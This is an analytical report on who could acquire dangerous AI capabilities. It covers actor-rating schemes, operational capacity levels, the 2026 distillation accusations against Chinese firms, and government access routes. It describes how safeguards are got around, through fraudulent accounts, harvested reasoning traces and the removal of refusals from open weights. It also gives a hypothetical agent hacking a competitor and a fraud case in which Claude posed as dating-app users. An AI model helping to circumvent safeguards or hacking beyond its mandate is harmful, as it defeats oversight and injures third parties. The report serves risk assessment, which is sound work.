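# Who could acquire dangerous AI capabilities, and how the order in which they get them changes the risk of misuse

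## The parts of the threat model and how an actor is rated

A threat model describes who might cause a particular harm, how they would get the means to do it, and what they would do next. Computer-security teams have long written threat models to decide which attackers to prepare for. AI developers, governments and research institutes now write them for AI systems, because some of these systems' useful abilities could also help someone do harm on a large scale. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that common threat models among the major developers cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

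Much of this work focuses on what an AI model can do, and less on who might use it. Zhang reviewed how developers assess their models before release and found that they routinely leave their assumptions about the attacker implicit, specify them inconsistently, or don't justify them. This matters because the same test result can mean different things for different actors. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, could not confidently rule out that its new model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" build weapons of mass destruction. The finding depends on the actor as well as the model. A lone amateur with the same model would face other obstacles, and a large, experienced weapons programme might gain very little from it.

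### What the analyst has to specify

A threat model of misuse needs five parts: the capability, the actor, how the actor gets the capability, what the actor intends to do with it, and the order in which this actor and others get it.

A *dangerous capability* is an ability of an AI system that could cause mass harm if someone misused it, such as autonomous hacking. Such an ability can also have legitimate uses, as skill with explosives does in quarrying. The analyst then estimates *uplift*, which is how much the system adds to what the actor could do without it. A satellite navigation device gives a tourist a lot of uplift and a local taxi driver almost none. The greatest uplift usually comes from a *frontier model*, which is one at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A model loses that label once newer models move well ahead of it.

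The actor needs a separate entry because a single capability can support several threat models. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes this point. A criminal organisation and a nation state might both want software that finds security flaws automatically, but they would use it differently, and the guidelines count them as distinct threat profiles.

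Describing an actor's route to a capability takes a few more terms. A model's *weights* are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Users can reach a *closed-weight model* only through the developer's service, whereas anyone may download the weights of an *open-weight model*. *Safeguards* are measures that stop a model from helping with harm, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. An actor who has the weights can get around them. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Every route also requires some *compute*, the processing power used to train or run AI models. Developing a leading model takes a huge amount of compute, and running a finished one takes much less.

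For the intended use, NIST asks assessors to write down the harm, the chain of tasks that leads to it, and how much the model would help with each task. The chain often includes physical steps. Someone who wants to release a pathogen, for example, must still obtain and handle the materials, and existing controls on those materials may affect the risk more than anything about the model.

The *order of arrival* is the sequence in which actors gain a capability, and the time between them. Suppose a common make of door lock has a hidden flaw. A locksmith discovers it on 1 March and is the *first holder*, the actor that has the capability before anyone else. The town's burglars work it out on 1 June, so the *lag* is three months. Those months are also *preparation time*, the period in which defenders have a capability and likely attackers do not, and the locksmith can use them to replace locks.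 But while nobody else knows about the flaw, the locksmith also has an *exclusive lead*, and only the locksmith's honesty protects the houses. The NIST template has no entry for order, but it includes an instruction to allow for society's level of preparedness, which depends partly on who arrived first and how long the lead lasted.

### Misuse and loss of control

*Misuse* is harm that a person or institution intends and an AI system helps cause. *Loss of control* is harm from an AI that acts against its users' wishes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction, listing cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions.

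Not everyone draws a sharp line between misuse and misalignment (an AI having goals its developers did not intend). In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo treats the two problems as close analogues. In a jailbreak, a person gives a model an input that makes it drop its safeguards, and Ngo points out that the technical problem is much the same if the input comes from another AI. On governance, Ngo compares a rogue AI to a concentration of power in human hands, and says that misuse and misalignment both differ radically depending on the actor. *AI Integrity* (2026), a work on hidden backdoors and secret loyalties in AI models, takes a somewhat similar approach. Its table of threat actors lists misaligned AI alongside nation states, insiders and terrorists, with a motive ("emergent goals from training") and a penalty if caught (retraining or decommissioning).

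Ngo's observation about actors seems right, and it is a good reason to specify the actor in every threat model. It is a weaker argument against distinguishing misuse from loss of control, because studying misuse requires finding out what a person or institution wants, while studying loss of control requires finding out what a trained system will do when nobody wants it to. Some cases are still hard to classify, such as when a company tells an AI agent to beat a competitor by any means and the agent breaks into the competitor's computers. If the managers wanted the break-in, this is misuse. If they would have forbidden it, they lost control of the agent. If they deliberately avoided asking about the agent's methods, the right label depends on evidence about their intentions that outsiders seldom have.

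### Preferences, willingness and resources

After naming an actor, the analyst has to judge how dangerous that actor is. *Assessing the Dangerousness of Malevolent Actors in AGI Governance*, an October 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum by Hinchcliffe and a co-author, proposes a simple way to do this using three factors. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.) The first is what the actor wants, and how much closer to catastrophe the world would be if the actor got it. The second is the actor's willingness to act on those preferences, especially by extreme methods such as hurting people or destabilising society. The third is the talent, money and AI components the actor can draw on. The word "malevolent" is slightly misleading, because the post applies it to anyone whose preferences make catastrophe more likely, even if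 they wish nobody ill. A company that wants higher profits can therefore qualify.

They call such wishes *risk-conducive preferences* and sort them by how directly they would lead to catastrophe, which they define as human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. An order 0 preference, such as a doomsday cult's desire for extinction, would directly cause a catastrophe if fully realised. An order 1 preference, such as a terrorist group's desire to radically reduce the human population, would significantly raise the chance of catastrophe without directly causing it. Order 2+ preferences contribute less directly, such as a firm's desire for ever more profit or a party's overly strong desire to win elections. Several other things would have to go wrong before any of these led to catastrophe.

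The orders measure how far an actor's preferences are from a global catastrophe, but not how likely they are to lead to one. Even a desire to reduce crime might lead a government to fix its own values in place permanently, if it pursued that goal through total surveillance. There are also far more governments that want less crime than cults that want extinction. The orders also leave out harm below the level of a global catastrophe. A gang that shuts down hospitals for ransom could kill many people while its preferences stayed at order 2+.

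Two junior researchers produced the scheme in about five days, working roughly four hours a day, and labelled it as initial thoughts. One of them later commented that the orders of preference had taken up more words than they deserved. Still, the basic structure agrees well with official guidance. NIST asks assessors to consider malicious actors' motivations, willingness and capacity to cause harm. It also asks them to consider how many such actors there may be, which the forum post leaves out.

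The number matters a good deal. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, build their estimates of yearly damage from four factors:

expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Preferences and willingness mainly affect the first two factors, and to some extent how much damage the attackers aim for. Resources mainly affect the chance of success. Ten thousand mildly dangerous actors of one type can therefore contribute more expected harm than a single very dangerous group, at least where the damage from one attack is limited.

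### Operational capacity as a scale for resources

"Resources" is a vague heading, but the American research organisation RAND offers a finer scale. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attacks on AI developers into five *operational capacity levels* according to the people, time, money and infrastructure behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five levels to the theft of research know-how instead of weights.

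| Level | Title | Staff | Time | Budget for the operation | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
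| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; insiders have far fewer resources but significant access |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover |
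| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The titles are only examples, and the resources in the other columns determine an attack's level. RAND treats the levels as thresholds along a continuum, each of which includes everything below it. RAND rates operations, so one actor can appear at several levels. The top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of efforts worldwide reach OC5. A capable group of hackers is operating only at OC2 when it sends out untargeted attacks. A careful rating therefore gives the level of operation an actor would commit to a particular goal, which may be well below the highest it could manage.

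OC3 includes both a ten-person hacking crew and a disgruntled employee with a staff pass, because defending against either takes a comparable investment. This grouping makes sense for a security team, but a threat modeller will usually want to rate the two separately.

A more serious limitation is that RAND designed the scale to measure the capacity to break in and steal, not the capacity to use what was stolen. Ten expert network intruders count as OC3 even if none of them could grow a bacterium. Zhang proposes six attributes that would include the missing knowledge and skills: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. Evaluators would set these before testing a model, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial starts. Six ratings are harder to compare than one, and the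 single scale will often be enough for theft or hacking. The six attributes are worth the extra work when the harm depends on specialist knowledge, as with biological weapons.

Murray and colleagues have already drawn on these levels to define the attackers in their models of AI-assisted cyberattack, including a ransomware group at OC3 and an attack on infrastructure at OC4. In seven of their nine scenarios, the AI systems available when they ran the study raised the estimated risk. They found no consistent tendency for AI to help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse, which is a reason not to assume that AI will mainly help the least capable actors. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

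### Four actors side by side

This example compares four invented actors who are all interested in an AI system that can find and exploit software flaws on its own. Each actor gets 1 point for preferences of order 2+, 2 for order 1 and 3 for order 0. It also gets 1 to 5 points for its willingness to cause serious harm, and its operational capacity level is its score for resources. The example multiplies the three scores, on the reasoning that an actor with almost none of one ingredient poses little danger however much it has of the others. The scores are illustrative, and the forum post contains no such formula.

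| Actor | Preferences | Willingness | Resources | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-seeking AI company | Profit, order 2+ (1) | Bends rules, avoids open crime (2) | Large expert staff and its own model, comparable to OC4 (4) | 8 |
| Major state | Advantage over a rival, order 2+ (1) | Runs covert operations, fears retaliation (3) | OC5 for its top priorities (5) | 15 |
| Ransomware gang | Money, order 2+ (1) | Attacks for a living, avoids targets that would provoke an army (4) | Ten professionals, OC3 (3) | 12 |
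| Doomsday cult | Human extinction, order 0 (3) | Preaches violence, has not yet attacked anyone (3) | One self-taught hacker, OC1 (1) | 9 |

The state ranks first, followed by the gang, the cult and the company. If a rich sympathiser hired ten experienced intruders for the cult, it would rise from OC1 to OC3. Its beliefs and its willingness to act on them would stay the same, but its product would rise from 9 to 27, moving it from third place to first. Even OC2 would put it first, with a product of 18. If the police arrested half the gang and seized its servers, the gang would fall to OC2 and its product would drop from 12 to 8, level with the company, though its members would want money as much as before.

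The new ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Budgets grow a millionfold between OC1 and OC5, while the scores rise only from 1 to 5. If budget ceilings replaced the scores, the state would still rate more than three hundred times higher than the cult, even after the sympathiser's gift. Which scale is better depends on the capability. If running a copy of the model is enough to do the harm, an actor only has to pass a threshold, and money beyond that point adds little, so the 1-to-5 scale fits better. If the harm takes a long campaign against strong defences, the budgets are closer to the truth. The cult has become three times as dangerous by the scores and a thousand times as dangerous by the budgets, and an analyst who watched only its ideology would have missed the increase.

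### How ratings go wrong

Willingness is the hardest of the three to observe. A record of violence is good evidence, but a group about to attack for the first time has no such record, and states hide theirs. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said the public never hears of the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they know about, so a count of public cases will make states look more restrained than they are.

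One substitute is to ask what the actor stands to lose. *AI Integrity* lists the consequences of being caught: diplomatic costs and possible sanctions for a nation state, prosecution for an insider, and military retaliation or prosecution for terrorists. This approach works reasonably well for an actor with a future to protect, but it is no use for assessing a cult that expects the world to end.

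Expert judgement does not fill the gap either. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change a particular kind of attack, their answers varied much more on the number of attackers and attempts than on the chance of success. Part of the reason is that a probability cannot exceed one while a count has no upper limit, but willingness enters the estimate through those counts. Testing offers limited help because, as NIST notes, an organisation may lack the time, infrastructure or specialist expertise to imitate a real attacker, and some realistic imitations would be dangerous or unethical. Analysts also risk counting willingness twice. RAND's scores for the feasibility of different attacks already allow for whether the attacker would go ahead given the costs and risks, so an analyst who multiplies them by a separate willingness score will rate cautious actors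 too low.

Resources are easier to see but can change suddenly. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost, by its estimate at the time, less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process). Someone who steals the weights pays only to run the model, not to train it. Citing press reports about models from Meta and the French developer Mistral, RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly.

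A stolen training method is useful only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to apply it, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, although a thief without them could still sell it to someone better equipped. So stealing methods helps an already strong actor most, while stealing weights can help a weak actor most. A sponsor can strengthen an actor as suddenly as either kind of theft, as in the cult's case. A rating of an actor's resources should therefore be dated and ideally list the events that would change it.

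The scheme's largest weakness is that it overlooks people who mean no harm. A developer may publish a model's weights to share the benefits of the technology, or an employee who fears corporate power may leak them on principle. Both would score close to zero on willingness to harm, yet Hinchcliffe and the co-author put these two cases at the top of their list of neglected scenarios, above infiltration by extremists and the radicalisation of staff. They ranked the list by likelihood using only intuition, but it is clear how public weights could enable misuse. Zhang explains that users can disable the monitoring and filters, train away the model's refusals and pass on copies, and the developer cannot recall any of them. Defenders of open release reply that wide access lets more researchers find and fix weaknesses. Zhang thinks it is increasingly unclear whether that argument will hold for cybersecurity,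 where a defender has to guard every point of entry because an attacker needs only one success.

Rating actors one at a time misses this danger, because the danger comes from the transfer between them. The remedy is to ask also who else would have the capability if each holder published it, sold it or lost it. The invented company had the lowest product of the four, but if it releases its model openly, the cult no longer needs to break into anything. The lag between the two then shrinks to the time the cult takes to download the weights and find computers that can run them.

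## Rival AI companies and other corporations

AI companies build the models in which dangerous capabilities first appear, so they are usually the first to have them. They also strongly influence who gets them next, because they choose whether to sell access, publish the weights or keep a model to themselves.

### What AI companies want

The simplest motive is revenue. According to Epoch AI's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), research costs are the main reason AI companies are not yet profitable. These costs give a company good reason to sell its newest model quickly and widely, including to customers it can't vet closely.

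Prestige helps companies attract those customers, along with investors and recruits. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which became the first Chinese model to top the Frontend Code Arena, a public ranking (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026). Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Chinese companies need good benchmark scores to win brand recognition, and that their approach to benchmarks makes them look a bit closer to the frontier than they are.

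Stated missions are harder to use as evidence of what a company will do. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay supporting open models, arguing in part that outside scrutiny makes them safer. According to Epoch AI, Meta then seemed to back away from this position, but later apparently planned to offer open versions of its next models "eventually". Zuckerberg may have been sincere throughout, but his essay would have been a poor guide to what Meta released.

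Fear of rivals can lead a company or its government to take more risk. After Kimi K3 came out, David Sacks, an AI investor and White House technology adviser, complained that America was "tying itself in knots" over AI policy. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described a dilemma in which tougher safety rules could slow US companies just as Chinese ones speed up, while looser rules raise the risk that someone releases a dangerous capability.

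### Leaders and followers

Leading companies have far more resources than those behind them. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese followers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai), combined. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers around twice what the Chinese company DeepSeek pays, after adjusting for purchasing power.

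Chinese AI companies also face a less obvious shortage of training data. US companies buy it from vendors such as Scale and Mercor, which pay experts in fields like medicine and finance to solve problems and write down their reasoning. The blog Interconnected, whose author visited most of the leading Chinese AI companies in 2026, reports that China has no comparable industry, and that one team had tried local vendors and found the quality poor. Alibaba and Xiaomi can draw on data from their other businesses, but independent companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax can't.

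Followers may also have more reason than leaders to publish their weights. A leader can charge a high price for a model that nobody else has, and would lose that advantage by giving the weights away. A follower might do better by offering a cheap, open model. After DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in early 2025, several Chinese companies did the same, and Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models. On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A follower that publishes its weights can therefore do more to spread a dangerous capability than the leader that had it first.

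### Training a model of one's own

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the two phases of training a company must complete to build its own model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. In post-training, the developer first has it imitate high-quality solutions (*supervised fine-tuning*), then gives it hard problems with checkable answers and rewards it for solving them (a form of *reinforcement learning*).

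Epoch AI compared three companies, including MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that each used only a minority of its research and development compute for the final training run. Much of the rest went to experiments to find out what works. A company that is behind can skip some of these experiments by copying a leader's ideas, but it would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

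All of this takes chips, and US export controls restrict the sale of the most advanced ones to China. On 3 December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, about how well the controls were working. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, named smuggling, intermediaries in third countries, and remote access to chips abroad as suspected ways around the controls. The opening statements are in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

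Huang told Scott, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). This was the first time Huang had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he added that no company could stop smuggling alone. Huang also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was passing them on to China or would do so.

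The admission is stronger evidence than the denial because it went against Nvidia's interests. The denial covers only what Nvidia believed about its customers, so it would still be true if a customer had fooled the company. Huang said Nvidia was still investigating whether Megaspeed, a buyer in Singapore, had diverted chips. Neither statement gives the number of smuggled chips, the figure an analyst would most want.

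Chinese companies can use chips that are outside China. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House's science and technology office, alleged that Moonshot had used Nvidia servers in Thailand to get around export controls (Park, 2026, *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted 'Covert Industrial Distillation' of Anthropic's Fable*). Estimates of a company's compute should therefore include what it rents as well as what it owns, and should give a wide range. Epoch AI thinks export controls will probably keep the US–China gap from narrowing much over the next two or three years, but is much less sure about the longer run.

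### How distillation works

Lambert thinks a Chinese company can get access to a banned American model far more easily than it can smuggle in tens of thousands of chips and set them up. This is a large part of the appeal of distillation, which trains a new model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher).

First, the company needs access to the teacher, though it never obtains the teacher's weights. OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using outputs to train competing models, and Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so a Chinese company that wants Claude's outputs has to use resellers or accounts with false identities. The company then sends the teacher large numbers of prompts about the skills it wants, such as programming, and saves the answers. It also tries to collect the teacher's *reasoning traces*, the step-by-step working behind each answer,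 which many developers hide to prevent this. It can also have the teacher remove errors from the collected material. The student then learns to reproduce the text through supervised fine-tuning. Later, during reinforcement learning, the student tries to solve problems and the teacher may grade its attempts.

Reasoning traces can make a large difference to how much a student model learns. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small open model on traces from three commercial models. On a test of simple mathematics problems, this student scored under 1% before training, 3% after training on questions and answers alone, and 52% to 55% after training on the traces. On a second mathematics test, however, it scored only 12% to 16% with traces, compared with 11% with questions and answers alone. The student's size also matters. DeepSeek's R1 scored about 80% on a competition mathematics test,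 while a student with 32 billion weights scored 73% and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%.

Skills can also carry over to subjects the company never asked about. In experiments, Anthropic found that distillation from a frontier model could help the student model gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, even when the collected exchanges contained little about either subject. Its explanation is that general reasoning ability improves performance on nearly every task.

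Some safeguards are more likely than others to pass from teacher to student. Filters, monitoring and account bans are separate from the teacher model, so the student cannot learn them from its answers. Trained refusals are part of the teacher's behaviour and could pass to the student, but a company that wants useful answers has little reason to keep refusals in its training data. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested a related case, using teachers that refused whenever a hidden trigger appeared. Students trained on the teachers' text picked up benchmark skills but little of the triggered refusal.

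Other experiments had mixed results. *Imprinting* (2026) found that student models generally moved towards their teacher's attitude to causing harm on one test, but found no consistent pattern on two others. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that distilled models leaked less private information than ordinary ones and produced only slightly more toxic text, but stereotyped about twice as often. Anthropic's statement that its safeguards "do not transfer" is therefore correct for its filters and monitoring, but probably too broad for the model's trained behaviour. The company doing the distilling could also add its own safeguards, although users could remove most of them if it published the weights.

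### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said it had traced the traffic through technical records and, in some cases, with help from industry partners. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

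A second account, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), named seven companies in September. On 8 September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published their own accusations against six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Five companies appear in both.

| Company | Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 | Named by the US agencies |
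|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July | Yes |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Over 23 million, May to July | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days | Yes |
| Z.ai | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days | Yes |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days | No |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Ran a reselling service through a shell company | Yes |
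| SenseTime | Not named | Bought transcripts of other people's exchanges | No |
| StepFun | Not named | Not named | Yes |

These counts cover different periods and include more than training data. Alibaba, for example, also used Claude for its own AI research. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own models' work, so part of their traffic served customers as well as training.

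In the case most relevant to misuse, Anthropic says Z.ai's researchers set out to copy the cyber skills of leading American models before the release of GLM-5.3. They first tried Anthropic's Fable but gave up because its cyber safeguards spoiled the results. They then turned to a rival company's top model and used an older Claude model mainly to grade its answers. Anthropic's safeguards worked, but Z.ai could look for weaker ones elsewhere. Withholding a model may be more effective, since Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use.

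### Is distillation the core of these companies' work?

The US agencies go further than Anthropic, calling distillation "the critical core" of the six companies' model development and citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns as evidence. But scale and sophistication reflect the effort the companies made, which doesn't establish how much they gained. CNAS makes a similar inference more carefully, arguing that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for such capable firms to spend so much on something that wasn't worth it. That is a good reason to think distillation helps, but it doesn't show that distillation matters more than everything else the companies do.

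Some of the agencies' details are also puzzling. They say DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025, months after R1 first came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but Sonnet 4.5's release would still fall outside the period they gave. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These problems are a reason not to rely on the agencies' finer claims, though they don't undermine the basic accusation.

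Lambert concluded from the February figures that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect, but that those of Moonshot and MiniMax could have totalled 150–400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. Lambert still doubted that distillation was a crucial factor. The September figures weaken the conclusion about DeepSeek, whose count for just two weeks in July was about eighty times its earlier total.

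Lambert's later essay *How distillation is used today* argues that distillation mostly helps at the start of post-training, especially when a company moves into a new subject. Much work remains after that, and distillation matters less as companies rely more on reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) agrees. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so another model's answers cannot replace them. DeepSeek had already trained one reasoning model without starting from another model's reasoning traces, though the result was less efficient and a little odd.

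Lambert also doubts the best-known accusation, that Moonshot distilled Fable to build Kimi K3. Kratsios made it in July, as SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reported, and the agencies repeated it in September. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on K3. In its September account of Moonshot, Anthropic described traffic that went mostly to its Opus models.

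Spending offers another test, because a company that could copy most of what it needed should have to run fewer experiments. Epoch AI found that MiniMax spent a relatively large share of its research compute on final training runs, which fits that prediction, but Z.ai did not. The comparison covers only three companies, so it is weak evidence either way. The decisive experiment would be to train the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, but CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the data nor the hundreds of millions of dollars needed.

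Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation gives a follower several times more capability for its compute, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. The word "core" therefore seems too strong, at least for all six companies. But the saving is still large, and it probably lets followers reach a given capability sooner. Cutting off their access would slow them down for a while, but Interconnected expects that China would then build its own data industry, since the business is cheap to enter.

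The average gain may also be a poor guide to any one dangerous capability. Epoch AI thinks the savings can be much bigger for a company that cares only about a narrow skill, and autonomous hacking is fairly narrow. British and American government testers found Kimi K3 significantly worse at cyber tasks than other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), although it had topped a coding ranking a week earlier. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, argues that Z.ai's GLM-5.1 was already an exception to the rule that distilled models are worse, and cites its cyber skills. Testing the dangerous skill directly is more sensible than relying on a model's general ranking.

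### The replies, and who stands to gain

In July, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American claims as lacking "any actual evidence" (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The ministry argued that Chinese models had come out too soon after American ones for copying to explain them. It also said that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. In September, the foreign ministry credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in Chinese state media. Moonshot had not responded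 to Kratsios's July accusation when Park reported it.

The ministry is right that distillation happens in both directions. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how the American company Thinking Machines used outputs from Kimi in training its Inkling model. But Moonshot had published Kimi's weights, so Thinking Machines had a legal way to learn from them. Pointing out that distillation is common doesn't answer the American complaint, which is mainly about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service.

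The accusers have interests of their own. Anthropic competes with the companies it named, and it used the February announcement to argue for chip export controls it already supported. TechInformed quoted Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at RAND, who noted that the timing matched the debate over chip exports. Willison (2026) reports that the technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it hypocritical for companies to forbid distillation after training on other people's unlicensed data. Anthropic had itself agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading pirated books, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. The US government wants to keep a technological lead, and it published its September advisory shortly before planned talks between Presidents Trump and Xi. The terminology can also favor one side. CNAS defines "adversarial distillation" in terms of foreign adversaries, so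 the term wouldn't cover an American company that did the same thing to a domestic rival.

The sceptics aren't neutral either. Lambert uses other models' outputs to build open ones, and Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that prefers distilling from models to paying humans for data. These interests don't make anyone wrong, but the least reliable claims are those that are both convenient for the people making them and hard to check, such as claims about how much distillation contributes. Anthropic's counts deserve somewhat more trust, because they come from its own records and the US agencies named most of the same companies. But the agencies may have relied partly on data from American AI companies, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

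### Corporations that buy access

Most corporations will never train or distil a frontier model. They buy access like any other customer, so the developer's safeguards apply to them. Their lawyers and the risk of losing money and reputation also restrain them. But they have staff, money and a legitimate reason to use AI heavily, which makes misuse harder to notice.

Fraud is the clearest documented case. Anthropic's September account describes a business that ran a network of dating apps in which about three of every four profiles were Claude posing as a person. Over two weeks, these personas sent roughly 2.36 million messages to users, who had to buy credits to keep talking. The business hired real people for the video calls. Claude almost never refused, because each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, with no sign that the user was paying under false pretences, and a developer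 would have to look at the whole business to detect the fraud.

Corporate espionage could work much like state espionage. Anthropic describes a hacker linked to Russian intelligence who used AI to steal a drone company's proprietary software, and then spent several days working out the design of an unannounced product. A competitor would have wanted much the same files. An AI provider might not need to hack anyone, since its customers type confidential information into its product. Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed their users' conversations, including confidential material from large companies, into Claude to produce training data.

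Market power is harder to judge because much of what a company might do to gain it is legal. A retailer could have AI agents watch its competitors' prices and respond within seconds. This would be ordinary competition unless its agents and its competitors' agents began, in effect, to fix prices. If Anthropic's account is right, the distillation campaigns are an example of companies using fraud against an AI service to improve their market position.

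The likely harm from these corporations is theft, deception or unfair competition, which are far less serious than mass casualties. The exceptions are firms that sell tools for attack. Anthropic found that commercial spyware vendors had misused Claude, and such a vendor can sell an AI-assisted capability to any customer, including a government that could not have built it alone.

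## Governments

Unlike companies, governments can use the law to demand access to a model, and they can pay for years of spying without expecting a profit. A government's legal powers mostly stop at its own border, so how much they help depends on where the leading AI companies are.

### Motives and means

Security is an easy motive to attribute to a government, but it is a poor guide to how that government will use an AI system. A state that fears a rival's hackers and a state that plans to attack both want a system that finds software flaws. A state's intentions may also change once it has the system.

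Governments may also want AI for war, repression, revenue or status. A state that wants it for war will try to use it in planning and combat. *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that American strikes on Iran in early 2026 used Anthropic's technology. A government that wants to repress its people needs to read and sort the messages of millions, which used to take a huge number of loyal officers. Revenue matters most to states that sanctions have cut off from ordinary trade, and the main example is North Korea, which steals cryptocurrency. A government that wants status will announce its AI capabilities, while one preparing for war will probably hide them, so public announcements are a poor guide to the more dangerous cases.

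RAND collected several rough estimates of states' cyber capacity. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and the US Defense Department set aside at least $3.7 billion for such operations in 2020. North Korea allegedly spends 10% to 20% of its military budget on them, or around $400 million to $800 million. For China, RAND cites a workforce of more than 175,000 hackers, a figure implied by the FBI director's remarks to a congressional committee. This figure warrants some caution because the committee decides the FBI's budget.

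A state's position in the AI industry probably predicts its access to dangerous capabilities better than its budget does. States can acquire such a capability in four main ways: funding or building it, buying it, compelling or taking over a domestic company, and stealing it. The table compares these routes for three kinds of state.

| Route | Hosts leading labs (United States) | Rival with its own AI industry (China) | Poor or sanctioned (North Korea) |
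|---|---|---|---|
| Fund or build | Has the money, chips and engineers, though most of the engineers work for companies | Can fund strong domestic companies, but export controls limit their chips | Lacks the chips and most of the engineers |
| Buy | Can sign contracts with the leading developers | Can buy domestic models openly, and American ones only in disguise | Can download open-weight models, or use false identities |
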